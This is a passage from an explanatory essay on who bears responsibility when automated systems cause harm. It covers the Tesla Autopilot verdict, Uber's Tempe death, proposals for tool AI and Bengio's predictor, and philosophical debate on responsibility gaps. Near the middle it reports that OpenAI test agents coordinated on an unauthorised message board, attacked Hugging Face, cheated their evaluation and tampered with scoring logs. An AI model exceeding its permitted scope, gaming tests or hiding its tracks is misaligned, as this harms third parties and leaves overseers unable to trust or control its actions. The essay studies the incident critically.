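Benavides Leon's estate and Angulo didn't deny that McGee had driven badly. They argued that Tesla's design had made bad driving easier and that its warnings were inadequate. They said Tesla could have used geofencing, which limits where software will run, to keep Autopilot off roads like this one, and could have watched drivers' eyes with a camera instead of checking for their hands on the wheel. They also said the emergency brakes were flawed because they responded only to objects in the car's own lane, and the Tahoe was outside it.

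The plaintiffs' strongest evidence was about monitoring. McGee had 23 strikeouts in about three months, many of them less than ten minutes apart, and often cleared them by pulling over and restarting Autopilot. On his last drive he already had one strikeout and was one warning away from another. Tesla's systems recorded all this, so the company could not say, as most makers can, that it had no way of knowing which customers would misuse its product. Yet it neither gave him more training nor significantly restricted his use of Autopilot.

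The NTSB, the federal accident investigator, had also warned Tesla. After a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, it urged Tesla and five other carmakers to restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for and to find better ways of checking drivers' attention, but Tesla didn't reply.

The evidence about marketing was harder to connect to McGee. A Tesla video had claimed that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. Two days before the crash, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said he would be shocked if human intervention didn't make driving less safe by the following year. But there is no evidence that McGee saw that video or heard Musk's claims, and he said that Musk had not influenced his decision to buy the car. He had probably watched other videos online, including one of people driving Teslas with their hands off the wheel, and he believed that the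 car would stop for a parked vehicle. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers, or 7 per cent, thought the car could drive itself, which would be dangerous if the same share of Tesla's customers believed it.

Judge Beth Bloom dismissed a separate claim of negligent misrepresentation before the trial, according to *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (Stempel, 2025). The jury still heard Musk's statements, which were relevant because one of Florida's tests for a defective design is whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect.

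### Tesla's defence

Tesla (2025) argued in a motion to overturn the verdict that McGee alone had caused the crash, because he was pressing the accelerator and no car would have stopped while he did so. He had admitted knowing that he was responsible for watching for stop signs. The plaintiffs' own experts also helped the defence. Alan Moore conceded that McGee could have crashed without Autopilot, as other drivers had at that junction, and Mary Cummings had no study showing that the name "Autopilot" confused anyone.

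The company also argued that no car on sale in 2019 had all three of the missing features. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because General Motors had sold a Cadillac with two of them since 2017. Its Super Cruise system worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to check that the driver was watching the road. The third alleged flaw, the failure to brake for objects outside the lane, is the least convincing. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, points out that a car with this feature might brake for harmless objects and cause a collision with the car behind.

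McGee's use of the accelerator is Tesla's best argument, but it doesn't rule out Autopilot as a cause. He pressed the pedal no more than a fifth of the way down, and Autosteer stayed on. Without Autosteer, a driver who bends to the floor is likely to drift out of his lane within seconds, and most drivers know this. Tesla's argument would be stronger in a case like the one in Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*, where a driver in Texas pushed the pedal all the way down, hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman.

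### The verdict

Tesla had won the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the driver had been drinking. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that Benavides was the first such case with a victim outside the car. Benavides Leon and Angulo had not bought a Tesla or agreed to its warnings, so Tesla could only blame someone other than them.

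On 1 August 2025 the jury put the cost of the death and injuries at $129 million.

| | Compensation | Tesla's 33 per cent | McGee's 67 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's estate | $59 million | $19.5 million | $39.5 million |
| Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million | $46.9 million |
| Total | $129 million | $42.6 million | $86.4 million |

The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, and which Tesla alone has to pay:

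$42.6 million + $200 million = $242.6 million

Florida generally makes each wrongdoer pay only for its own share of the fault, so Tesla doesn't owe McGee's $86.4 million. McGee doesn't have to pay it either, because he was not a defendant, as The Express Tribune's *Florida jury orders Tesla to pay $243m in 2019 autopilot crash* (2025) explains. He had already settled with the plaintiffs. Tesla, with a third of the blame, has to pay nearly twice the total compensation, while McGee, with two-thirds, pays only his settlement.

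The percentages look more exact than they are. If the crash needed both a distracted driver and a car that let him stay distracted, nobody can measure which caused more of it. The jurors were comparing faults and had no legal formula for doing so. Their figures also had to add up to 100, so they could not assign more blame to Tesla without assigning less to McGee. Moral blame doesn't have to add up to a fixed total, as the Grok case showed.

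The split also matters for the punitive damages, which Florida usually caps at three times the compensation. Lincoln Daily News' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash* reports that the two sides had made an agreement about the cap before the trial and then disagreed about what it meant. Tesla multiplies only its own share:

3 × $42.6 million ≈ $128 million

That would bring the total down to about $170 million. The plaintiffs multiply the whole $129 million by three, which gives a cap of $387 million and leaves the award unchanged. If the jury had held Tesla 52 per cent responsible, the punitive damages would have been within the cap under either calculation.

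### The appeal

Tesla rejected a $60 million settlement offer before the trial, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026). After losing, it asked Bloom to throw out the verdict, order a new trial or reduce the damages. She refused in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026). By then, Tesla had settled at least four other Autopilot lawsuits instead of going to trial, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash*.

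Bloom had also penalised Tesla in October 2025 over its handling of crash data. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* says she called Tesla's violations "willful", after an independent researcher recovered data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs didn't exist. Tesla says she had found no bad faith before the trial, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers used the subject to inflame the jury.

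The case is now before the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, whose attorneys general all support Tesla. In November 2026 the company again urged the court to throw out the verdict (Mike Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*), and the judges had not yet ruled. The punitive damages look more likely to be overturned than the finding of fault. Florida reserves them for conduct about as blameworthy as manslaughter, and in 2025 a state appeals court refused to allow them in a case over another fatal Autopilot crash.

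Tesla and its supporters also warn that carmakers will stop adding safety features if a reckless driver's misuse of one can cost them $243 million. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replies that liability encourages companies to make safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). Each side has money at stake. The warning would be more persuasive if removing Autopilot were the only way to avoid liability, but a company could also keep it and supervise drivers better. In 2021, Tesla began using a cabin camera to monitor drivers in some models.

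### The Uber death in Tempe

A year before the Key Largo crash, on the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crossing. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental system that did all the driving. Uber employed Rafaela Vasquez to sit behind the wheel and take over if the system made a mistake. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path.

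By the time the system determined that a collision was imminent, it was too late for normal braking. Uber had designed the system not to brake in such an emergency and to rely on Vasquez instead. The company had also turned off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic brakes. Vasquez was looking down towards her phone. She looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer with 0.02 seconds left.

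In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the NTSB gives Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash and lists Uber's poor safety culture among the contributing factors. It also concludes that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, in the Arizona State Law Journal, raises the question of whether anyone in Vasquez's seat could reasonably be expected to respond instantly. But she would not have needed to respond instantly if she had been watching the road.

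Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family. A prosecutor who reviewed the case said in 2019 that she saw no basis for charging the company. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide, but pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years' supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023).

Uber had more control over what happened in Tempe than Tesla had in Key Largo. It built the system, put it on a public road, disabled the car's automatic emergency braking and employed the driver. Yet only the driver, Vasquez, was convicted. This is partly because a criminal court decides whether each defendant is guilty and can't assign a company 33 per cent of the blame. The settlement also meant that no civil jury compared Uber's fault with hers. Vasquez fits the idea of a moral crumple zone better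 than McGee does, since Uber had made her the last safeguard, though she chose to look at her phone.

### Why people supervise badly

The NTSB calls long spells of distraction like Vasquez's a typical effect of "automation complacency", the tendency to stop checking a machine that keeps getting things right. In a study published in 2018, Trent Victor of Volvo Cars and colleagues ran three test-track experiments in which 106 drivers supervised a very reliable self-driving car for 30 minutes. Then the car in front swerved out of the lane to reveal a stationary car or a rubbish bag, and the driver had to act. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28 per cent) crashed while looking at the object, because they expected the car to deal with it. Telling drivers about the system's limits didn't solve the problem.

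Drivers on a test track may assume that the researchers won't let them come to harm, so the rate on a real road could be lower. But these drivers also had reminders and no phone, so the real rate could also be higher. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh reported an experiment that suggests why the phone matters. Forty people monitored automation in a simple flight simulator. People who also had other tasks often missed failures when the automation's reliability stayed constant. People caught failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only job.

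This means that a better machine can produce more accidents, at least for a while. The rate of crashes depends on how often the automation fails and on how often the driver misses the failure. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system fails once in 1,000 miles and its wary driver misses one failure in 100. That makes one crash every 100,000 miles. If engineers improve the system until it fails once in 10,000 miles, and the driver relaxes and misses one failure in five, there is a crash every

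10,000 × 5 = 50,000 miles

Crashes are twice as common even though the automation is ten times as reliable. Further improvement would eventually make up for the driver's inattention, but people would die in the meantime.

Norbert Wiener worried that machines would act too fast for people to stop them. But in the Key Largo crash the driver, McGee, could have had eleven seconds and a clear view, which is some evidence that machines' speed is not the main danger. He had got used to a car that usually drove without his help.

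This does not excuse McGee, because the drivers in Victor's study were watching the road and he was not. But it weakens a company's defence that it told its customers to pay attention. Boeing relied on pilots to respond within seconds without properly testing whether they would. A carmaker that relies on its customers to stay alert should find out how often they don't. Tesla could have started by examining McGee's 23 strikeouts.

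## The proposal to build advanced AI as a tool

Tesla let its software steer and relied on the driver to step in. Some AI researchers would reverse these roles for advanced AI. The system, which they call tool AI, would advise people on what to do, and nothing would happen until a person acted on the advice. If the proposal works, people could have a very intelligent machine without the goals that Carlsmith and Yudkowsky fear.

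### Showing the answer or acting on it

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for tool AI in a 2012 critique of the research group now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The forum post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints the argument. His main example was Google Maps, which scores several routes on things like distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who doesn't like the route can change the settings or ignore it.

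Karnofsky described both tools and agents as programs that first calculate which action would score highest on some measure, given the data they have. A tool then displays that action and its likely effects, while an agent carries it out. The two can be equally intelligent because they share the first step. But Karnofsky saw no reason to expect a tool to trick anyone, because neither of its steps is an instruction to get a particular result in the world.

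He thought that nearly all software already worked this way or easily could. IBM's Watson answered questions aloud on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as well have listed its best guesses with a score for each. He expected general AI to follow the same pattern.

Karnofsky also answered the obvious objections. A tool might need more data, but it could recommend what to collect instead of collecting it. It might help to design a better version of itself, but the process could stop after a set number of rounds and produce another tool. Others argued that somebody would build an agent anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. He replied that anyone so reckless was unlikely to use a theory of safe agents either, so the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. That is a fair reply to a group working on such a theory, but it also means that one team's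 decision to build a tool does not protect anyone from another team's agent.

### Why tools might become agents

Yudkowsky, who had co-founded the institute, replied the same year. The 2023 forum thread *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* sums up two of his points: tool AI would be hard to build, and it wasn't clear that people would or should develop general AI that way. Google Maps is easy to check because a driver cares mostly about the time a route takes. A plan to cure cancer could have thousands of effects, and the program would have to select which to display. To select well, it would need a model of what people care about, and building that model is a large part of the problem tool AI was meant to avoid.

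This objection is somewhat weaker than it once was. One participant in the 2023 thread pointed out that chatbots mostly interpret requests with common sense. A robot that ran on a similar model could probably fill a cauldron on request without flooding the room. But a system can understand a request and still give an incomplete account of a complicated plan, so the person who approves the plan may not know what they are approving.

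The essayist who writes as Gwern made a different argument, about competition, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. People don't want good directions, he points out, so much as they want to be at their destination without driving. A person who has to approve each step also slows the system down, and this matters more as the machine improves. Suppose a program takes a minute to prepare a decision and a person takes another minute to approve it. Removing the person doubles the speed. If a better program needs only one second, removing the person makes the process

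(1 + 60) ÷ 1 = 61 times as fast

Gwern uses the trading firm Knight Capital as an example. A high-speed trading firm couldn't stay profitable if people had to approve its orders, so it isn't surprising that people struggled to find the fault in time. Chess shows that the person may eventually stop being useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of a program, human judgement at first improved on the program's suggestions. According to Gwern, by about 2007 players were increasingly losing games through their own mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

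Gwern also expects agents to be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can act can choose what to learn from. A medical trial that can stop early often needs only a fraction of the patients a fixed trial needs, and an AI that chooses its own data or experiments should have a similar advantage. He adds that an agent can always match a tool by only talking, provided it has learned when acting doesn't help. This is a good argument about performance, but it leaves out safety. Buyers and regulators might accept a slower system if the faster one sometimes caused a disaster, and Gwern agrees that the law and fear of accidents could delay the shift from tools to agents.

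So far Gwern's prediction has done better than Karnofsky's. The chatbots that became popular in late 2022 looked much like tool AI, since they answered questions and left people to act on the answers. A participant in the 2023 thread credited Karnofsky with partly foreseeing them, but thought Gwern was winning because developers were already turning them into agents as fast as they could. Companies now sell agents that can write, run and correct software after a single request.

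### Services, and three properties to keep apart

In 2019, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed a version of tool AI that allows systems to act. He expected advanced AI to consist of many separate services, such as translating, designing a part or testing a program, each with a limited task, budget and time. Some services would help develop new ones. AI could then improve quickly, and the services together could do anything a superintelligent agent could, without any single system having long-term goals or rewriting itself.

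Drexler's picture resembles how companies divide work among specialists. But companies also have managers, who decide what the specialists do next, and Gwern's argument about speed applies to managers too. If a firm gives that job to an AI and lets it call on the services freely, the firm has built an agent out of them. Charles Perrow would also have worried about how hundreds of fast services might affect each other, even if each kept to its task.

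Anthony Aguirre is a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on AI risk. In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, he argues that the main danger comes from systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once. A chess engine is intelligent but neither general nor autonomous. A self-driving car has a good deal of autonomy and some intelligence, but it can only drive. Aguirre would allow powerful systems that lack at least one of the three properties, and would stop companies from building systems that combine them.

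He would also increase liability for systems that combine the three properties. A developer or operator of a system with all three would face strict liability by default, and each responsible party could have to pay the victim's whole loss. Under Florida's rule, by contrast, Tesla owed only its own share of the compensation. Systems that clearly lacked one of the properties could qualify for ordinary fault-based rules. This would give companies a financial reason to leave out autonomy or generality when a customer didn't need it.

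The proposal's weak point is autonomy, because someone else can add it later. A company might sell a general and intelligent model that only answers questions, and a customer could connect it to a bank account and let it run. Aguirre's rule would at least let a victim sue both the company and the customer, but the company would object, with some justification, that it had sold a tool. His three properties also leave out how large an effect a system can have, which made MCAS and nuclear warheads deadly. Aguirre could reply that existing law already covers such machines, and that he is trying to deal with something new.

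### Bengio's predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, has developed the idea of tool AI further. He thinks that the way companies now train AI can give it goals nobody wrote, whereas Karnofsky assumed that a program would be a tool as long as nobody wrote an instruction to act. A model first learns to imitate text by people who were pursuing their own goals. Developers then reward it for completing tasks or for giving answers that people like, which can teach it to flatter them.

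Yoshua Bengio's alternative is "Scientist AI", a system that predicts what is true and has no preference about what happens next. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit organisation in Montreal, to build it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the mathematical argument for its safety. LawZero's press release of 2 July 2026, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*, compares the system to a scientist, who tries to understand the world, and contrasts it with an agent, which tries to change it.

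The design begins with the training data. When a source makes a claim, the predictor records that the source made it and treats the truth of the claim as a separate question. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a Flat Earth Society web page that says the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. An ordinary language model learns to write more text like this, while the predictor would learn that the society made the claim and try to explain why, giving the claim itself almost no chance of being true. It should likewise treat a person's wish to survive or gain power as a fact about that person.

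The predictor then learns to assign probabilities to statements. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities a perfect reasoner would reach by updating some initial beliefs on all the data. Training pushes the predictor towards that target and never rewards it for what happens after it answers. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence-invariance. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail could start a run on the bank and so come true. An ordinary system rewarded when its forecasts come true might learn to make such forecasts. The predictor may estimate the effect of publishing the forecast, but its training gives it no credit for causing the run.

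A separate program, which people can inspect, screens each answer. It uses the predictor to estimate how much the answer would raise the chance of a harm the designers have named, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large.

That leaves the possibility that training produces a predictor that lies about harm. Bengio and colleagues limit the probability of this with a formula:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

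They group possible predictors by how far their answers are from the target. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R is one in a billion and C is a thousand, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured R or C.

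Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because they consider only harms that require many coordinated errors, or very large ones. If a plot needed 20 separate false assurances of safety, and a predictor gave each by mistake with an independent probability of one in ten, the chance of all 20 would be

0.1²⁰, or one in 100 billion billion

But the errors may not be independent. A predictor with one bad blind spot, say about a particular kind of virus, could give all 20 false assurances for the same reason. The team expects C to be modest because training contains no signal that favours dangerous predictors, so it could favour them only by accident. Most of the argument depends on these two expectations. Given these, the proof takes only a few lines of algebra, as the team acknowledges in the paper.

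The paper states four main assumptions:

- Training doesn't make dangerous predictors much more common than they were at the start.
- Dangerous predictors are rare at every level of error.
- The training process never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers.
- The initial beliefs and the data are neutral, so nobody has chosen them to steer the system towards harm.

The third assumption is partly under the designers' control, though Bengio and colleagues admit that its strict mathematical form is hard to verify by observing a system's behavior. They also haven't supplied a finished method for separating claims from facts across a vast collection of text. Their argument doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data, groups of predictors working together, misuse, or the safety of agents built on top of the predictor.

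In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* described the system as still under construction, with a planned use as a guardrail for other AI systems. This would partly answer Gwern's objection, because a predictor could check an agent's actions far faster than a person could. But the agent would still act without a person approving each step, so the proposal would be closer to one machine supervising another than to Karnofsky's driver with a map.

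### Whether a tool stays a tool

Karnofsky's two steps also make it easy to turn a tool into an agent. A user can ask the system which action would best achieve a goal, have a second program carry out the answer, report the result and ask again. Karnofsky saw it as an advantage that programmers can separate the calculation from the action, but they can also easily recombine the two.

The best evidence on how often people do this comes from *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. It covers the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI agents to other software. Under this standard, a small program called a server offers the agent one or more "tools", which here means single functions such as searching a database or sending an e-mail. Developers publish many of these servers openly, so outsiders can count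 them.

Stein searched GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and Smithery, a registry of servers. After removing duplicates and using a language model to filter out unrelated code, he had 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools, created between November 2024 and February 2026. The language model also sorted the tools by what they do. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file, making a payment or steering a drone. To check the sorting, fourteen people with higher degrees in machine learning each labelled 100 tools, and their labels matched the model's 81 per cent of the time.

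| What the tool does | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Reads data | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Analyses data | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Acts | 36.0% | 64.8% |

Most published tools only read or analyse, but developers far more often download the ones that act. Action tools' share of downloads rose from 27 per cent in November 2024 to 65 per cent in February 2026. Much of the growth came from tools that let an agent control a web browser or a whole computer, and it is harder to predict what an agent will do with these. The number of servers that can make payments also rose, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

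The download figures are less reliable than those for published tools. Stein could match only 3,854 servers to download records. The calculation counts each download as one use of every tool on the server, although someone may install a server without an agent ever using it. Developers trying things out probably account for many of the downloads. Most of the tools are for software development, where an "action" may be only a change to a file that a programmer will read later.

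The study also can't show what share of AI use involves agents, because it counts only tools made for agents and so leaves out someone asking a chatbot for a recipe. It does show that developers increasingly equip agents to act. That partly supports Gwern, but people are still involved. Stein cites a survey in which 68 per cent of those who had used agents usually allowed no more than ten steps before a person intervened.

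Agents are also starting to help build the software that other agents use. Stein found signs of AI help in 6 per cent of new servers in January 2025 and 62 per cent in February 2026. Karnofsky had imagined people deciding, one careful step at a time, how much freedom to give a tool. They can still do so, but reviewing each new capability becomes harder when AI helps to write thousands of them.

### Misuse of a tool that stays a tool

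Even if a system remains a tool, its answers can be dangerous, because someone may ask for something dangerous. A general predictor could help such a person far more than the drug-discovery model that designed poisons, since it could also estimate which plan was most likely to work and whether the police would notice.

Bengio's guardrail should withhold such answers, but only if the owner leaves it in place and has specified the right harms. A government that wanted to attack its neighbours could remove the guardrail or define harm in a way that leaves out attacks on them. The predictor's answers would still be honest, which would make them more useful for the attack. Gwern mentions the same problem, and Bengio and colleagues say that their argument doesn't deal with deliberate misuse.

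A tool can also do harm through people who mean well. Gwern expects people to check its answers less as they come to trust it, which fits the experiments on drivers who were used to reliable automation. Even Google Maps can slow everyone's journey if it sends too many drivers down the same side street, though each route may be the fastest for one car. No single driver causes the traffic jam, and approving each route separately wouldn't prevent it.

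Karnofsky's proposal still has value because it removes one possible source of harm, the system's own pursuit of a goal. People would still have to deal with malice and carelessness, but they have long experience with both. The proposal's value depends on how badly agents behave, and some behaved very badly in July 2026.

### The attack on Hugging Face

That month OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could break into computer systems. About 1,200 of them, which were supposed to be working separately, communicated through a message board that OpenAI hadn't authorised. Many then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had ordered them to. Press reports say about 700 took part.

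Two researchers from METR and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining what the agents had done, and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). One of the three, Greenblatt (2026), writes in a summary of the same title that within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on the whole test. The agents then spent days working together to get the scoring system to accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with its logs.

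Unlike NotPetya, which had only the methods its programmers gave it, the OpenAI agents found new ones, shared what they learned, divided the work and changed their plans when something failed. According to a LessWrong post about the investigation, one agent also concluded that another was acting maliciously and refused to take part. A fixed program couldn't have joined a plan its programmers hadn't thought of, or refused to take part for that reason.

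The attack fits Carlsmith's description of agentic planning much better than any machine in the earlier cases does. It is weaker evidence for his larger fear, because the agents seem to have been trying to do well on a test, not to gain lasting power, and nobody is known to have died. NotPetya, which had little or no intelligence, did far more damage.

In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio hypothesizes that training by trial and error produces systems that look for the actions most likely to earn a reward, and that agents with overlapping goals have a reason to communicate. This would explain their behavior without requiring them to be conscious or to hate anyone. If he is right, more capable agents with the same sort of training would find better ways to cheat.

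Tool AI would probably have prevented the attack, because the systems could only have suggested commands for people to run. It would also have been expensive. If each of 1,200 agents proposed one command a minute, and a person needed ten seconds to check each one, OpenAI would have needed

1,200 ÷ 6 = 200 people

checking without a break. They would soon have been tired, and some of the commands might have looked harmless on their own. A company under pressure from competitors has an obvious reason not to hire them. It could also run fewer agents, more slowly.

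OpenAI made and deployed these agents, and its own staff ran the test, so it could not blame an outside maker or a customer, as xAI could when people misused Grok. It chose the task, the safeguards and the number of agents. Perhaps nobody there foresaw this particular attack, but a company that tests how well its agents can break into computers should expect that some of them might break into one they weren't meant to. Bengio insists that describing agents as "seeking" things doesn't absolve their developers, since the behaviour results from how those companies chose to build AI. The incidents of 2026 also led to new bills on liability.

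One company also controlled most of the evidence. METR has since asked for broader powers in such cases, including access to complete transcripts, interviews with staff and the chance to run the models and reproduce what they did, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A commenter on the LessWrong post blamed OpenAI, not the investigators, for the restrictive terms of access, and wanted a neutral body to have the kind of access the NTSB gets after a plane crash. That proposal seems reasonable, especially after the dispute over Tesla's crash data. Without independent access to the records, a court deciding whether OpenAI took reasonable care would depend largely on what OpenAI chose to keep and disclose.

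## How moral philosophy and economics divide responsibility

Nobody at OpenAI told its agents to attack Hugging Face in July 2026, and perhaps nobody there foresaw it. Philosophers have argued for two decades about whether anyone can deserve blame for harm of that kind. Economists mostly leave blame aside and ask who should pay for the harm, so that people take worthwhile precautions. The two approaches can lead to different people being held responsible, since the person best placed to prevent a harm may have done nothing wrong.

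### Control, knowledge and learning machines

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias, then at the University of Kassel, based a rule for machines on the two usual conditions of blame, which are control and knowledge. By describing in the instructions what a machine does in normal use, the maker hands control of it to the operator. The operator is then responsible for the results if the machine behaves as described, and the maker is responsible if it doesn't. For example, someone who burns down his house with an ordinary candle is to blame for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Under this rule, Boeing kept most of the responsibility for MCAS because it left the software out of the 737 MAX pilots' manual.

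Matthias thinks the rule fails for machines that learn while they work. One of his examples is an office tower's lift system that learns by trial and error where people will be waiting. Suppose it leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. Nobody in the building gave an order that caused the delay. The maker can reply that the system had changed its own settings since installation, so the company could not have predicted or prevented this delay. If that is true, nobody had enough control to deserve the blame, a situation Matthias calls a responsibility gap.

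The maker can't remove all the errors, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some. Matthias describes a gradual loss of control as programming techniques change. Early programmers wrote every line and could check it. People who train a neural network get a mass of numbers they can test but can't read. People who breed programs by simulated evolution don't even write the resulting program. He considers it unrealistic to give up such machines and concludes that morality and law must find a new way to deal with the gap in responsibility.

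The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to war in "Killer Robots" (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers may have warned the army that it could choose the wrong targets. The commander sent it out but didn't choose this target. Punishing the aircraft would be pointless, since it can't suffer. Sparrow concludes that armies should not use such weapons, because a just war requires someone who can answer for the deaths.

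Unpredictability is a weaker excuse for the commander than it looks. An officer who shells a town with inaccurate guns is responsible for the houses he hits, even though he can't predict which ones. Sparrow thinks this comparison becomes unfair once the machine really makes its own choices, but it is hard to see why taking a risk should be more excusable when its source is less predictable.

### The critics of the gap

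Matthias concedes in a footnote that the lift maker might still be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings. He treats this as a separate matter, but much of the case against him depends on it. A maker that can't foresee a particular accident can often foresee accidents of that type. In another of his examples, a robot pet that has learned to gallop to save its battery runs into a small child. Perhaps nobody could have predicted the galloping, but a company that sells a toy that tries new ways of running, for use in homes with small children, can predict collisions and limit the toy's speed.

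*Black Boxes, Clear Duties* (Blog of the APA, 2025) makes this argument about current AI. Developers already know that chatbots invent facts and that systems struggle in situations unlike their training data, so they have a duty to watch for both. Drawing on the philosopher Daryl Koehn, the article argues that developers deserve less blame for truly unforeseeable harm but must still respond to it, starting with a quick repair.

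Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard propose treating AI systems somewhat as medieval English law treated dogs, according to Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*. They would sort systems by how much risk they pose and whether anyone can be made to answer for them. A city's advice chatbot is like a Pomeranian, whose owner pays for the occasional mistake. Software that ranks emergency patients is more like a pit bull and needs closer regulation. An open model that thousands of people have copied and altered is like a fox, which nobody owns. The comparison works well for the first two, because dogs learn and can't be fully predicted, yet an owner can be responsible for a bite without having foreseen it. It is less helpful for the third, because a person harmed by the model has no owner to hold responsible.

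Two philosophers have more directly challenged the concern about a gap. Daniel Tigard argued in "There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap" (2021) that responsibility takes several forms. People can demand an explanation from a company, or insist that it correct the system, even if nobody there deserves punishment. Peter Königs asked in 2022 why a gap would be a problem at all. In *The Accountability Horizon* (2026), Tibebu and Shemtaga summarise his view as holding that existing institutions can absorb the remaining uncertainty. Matthias himself gives an example that fits this view. If radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive and a technician on Earth loses a remote-controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, nobody is at fault and society bears the cost.

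Tigard is persuasive about explanation and repair, but a grieving family may also want someone to deserve punishment. The philosopher John Danaher calls the lack of such a person a retribution gap. The family's wish is understandable, but it doesn't make anyone guilty, and a court that acts on it may punish a scapegoat. Königs seems right that a death without a culprit is not always worse than one with a culprit. If a machine kills 20 people a year where careless drivers used to kill 100, the machine is an improvement even if nobody deserves blame for the 20 deaths.

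Tibebu and Shemtaga claim to have proved that the gap is real in some systems. They consider groups of people and AI agents that influence each other in a loop, and set conditions for dividing responsibility. No member may bear more of it than they could foresee, and the shares must add up to the whole outcome. Above a certain level of autonomy, these conditions conflict. Roughly speaking, if three participants could each have foreseen only a quarter of what led to a death, their shares can total at most three-quarters, which leaves a quarter of the responsibility unassigned.

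The mathematics may be sound, but the result depends heavily on the second condition, and there is little reason to accept that condition for blame. The Mars technician's case shows that some losses are nobody's fault. The condition makes more sense for compensation, because somebody has to bear the whole cost. But a law can make several people liable for the whole cost without claiming that each foresaw all of it.

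The gap is clearest when no owner exists. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) imagine an AI that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. They would let courts take the AI's money or stop its software, much as maritime courts can seize a ship when its owner is out of reach. This would compensate victims only up to what the AI had earned, and it wouldn't excuse the person who had set it up to keep running after all supervision ended.

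### Tools that do not learn

Matthias's argument doesn't produce a responsibility gap for a tool with fixed rules. He says errors in an ordinary program are always the programmer's errors, which someone can find and fix. MCAS, Knight Capital's trading router and the Morris worm all ran on rules that people had written and could have read.

A large fixed program can surprise its makers as thoroughly as one that learns. NASA, for example, probably lost the Mars Polar Lander without any part breaking. But the makers of a fixed program could have discovered the problem in advance, so their ignorance is a weaker excuse. How much weaker depends on how much testing we could fairly have expected of them.

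Most chatbots fall between a fixed program and Matthias's lifts. The company stops changing the model before customers use it, so it can test the version it sells even though it can't read the model line by line. An agent that keeps notes and acts on them later is closer to the lifts, but people chose to let it keep notes, and others can question that choice. Mondaq's *When Your AI Agent Acts On Its Own* summarises work by Daniel Gervais and John Nay, who note that courts already attribute intentions to corporations, which have no minds. Gervais and Nay see no reason why an agent's autonomy should stop a court from tracing its conduct to the people behind it.

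### Many hands

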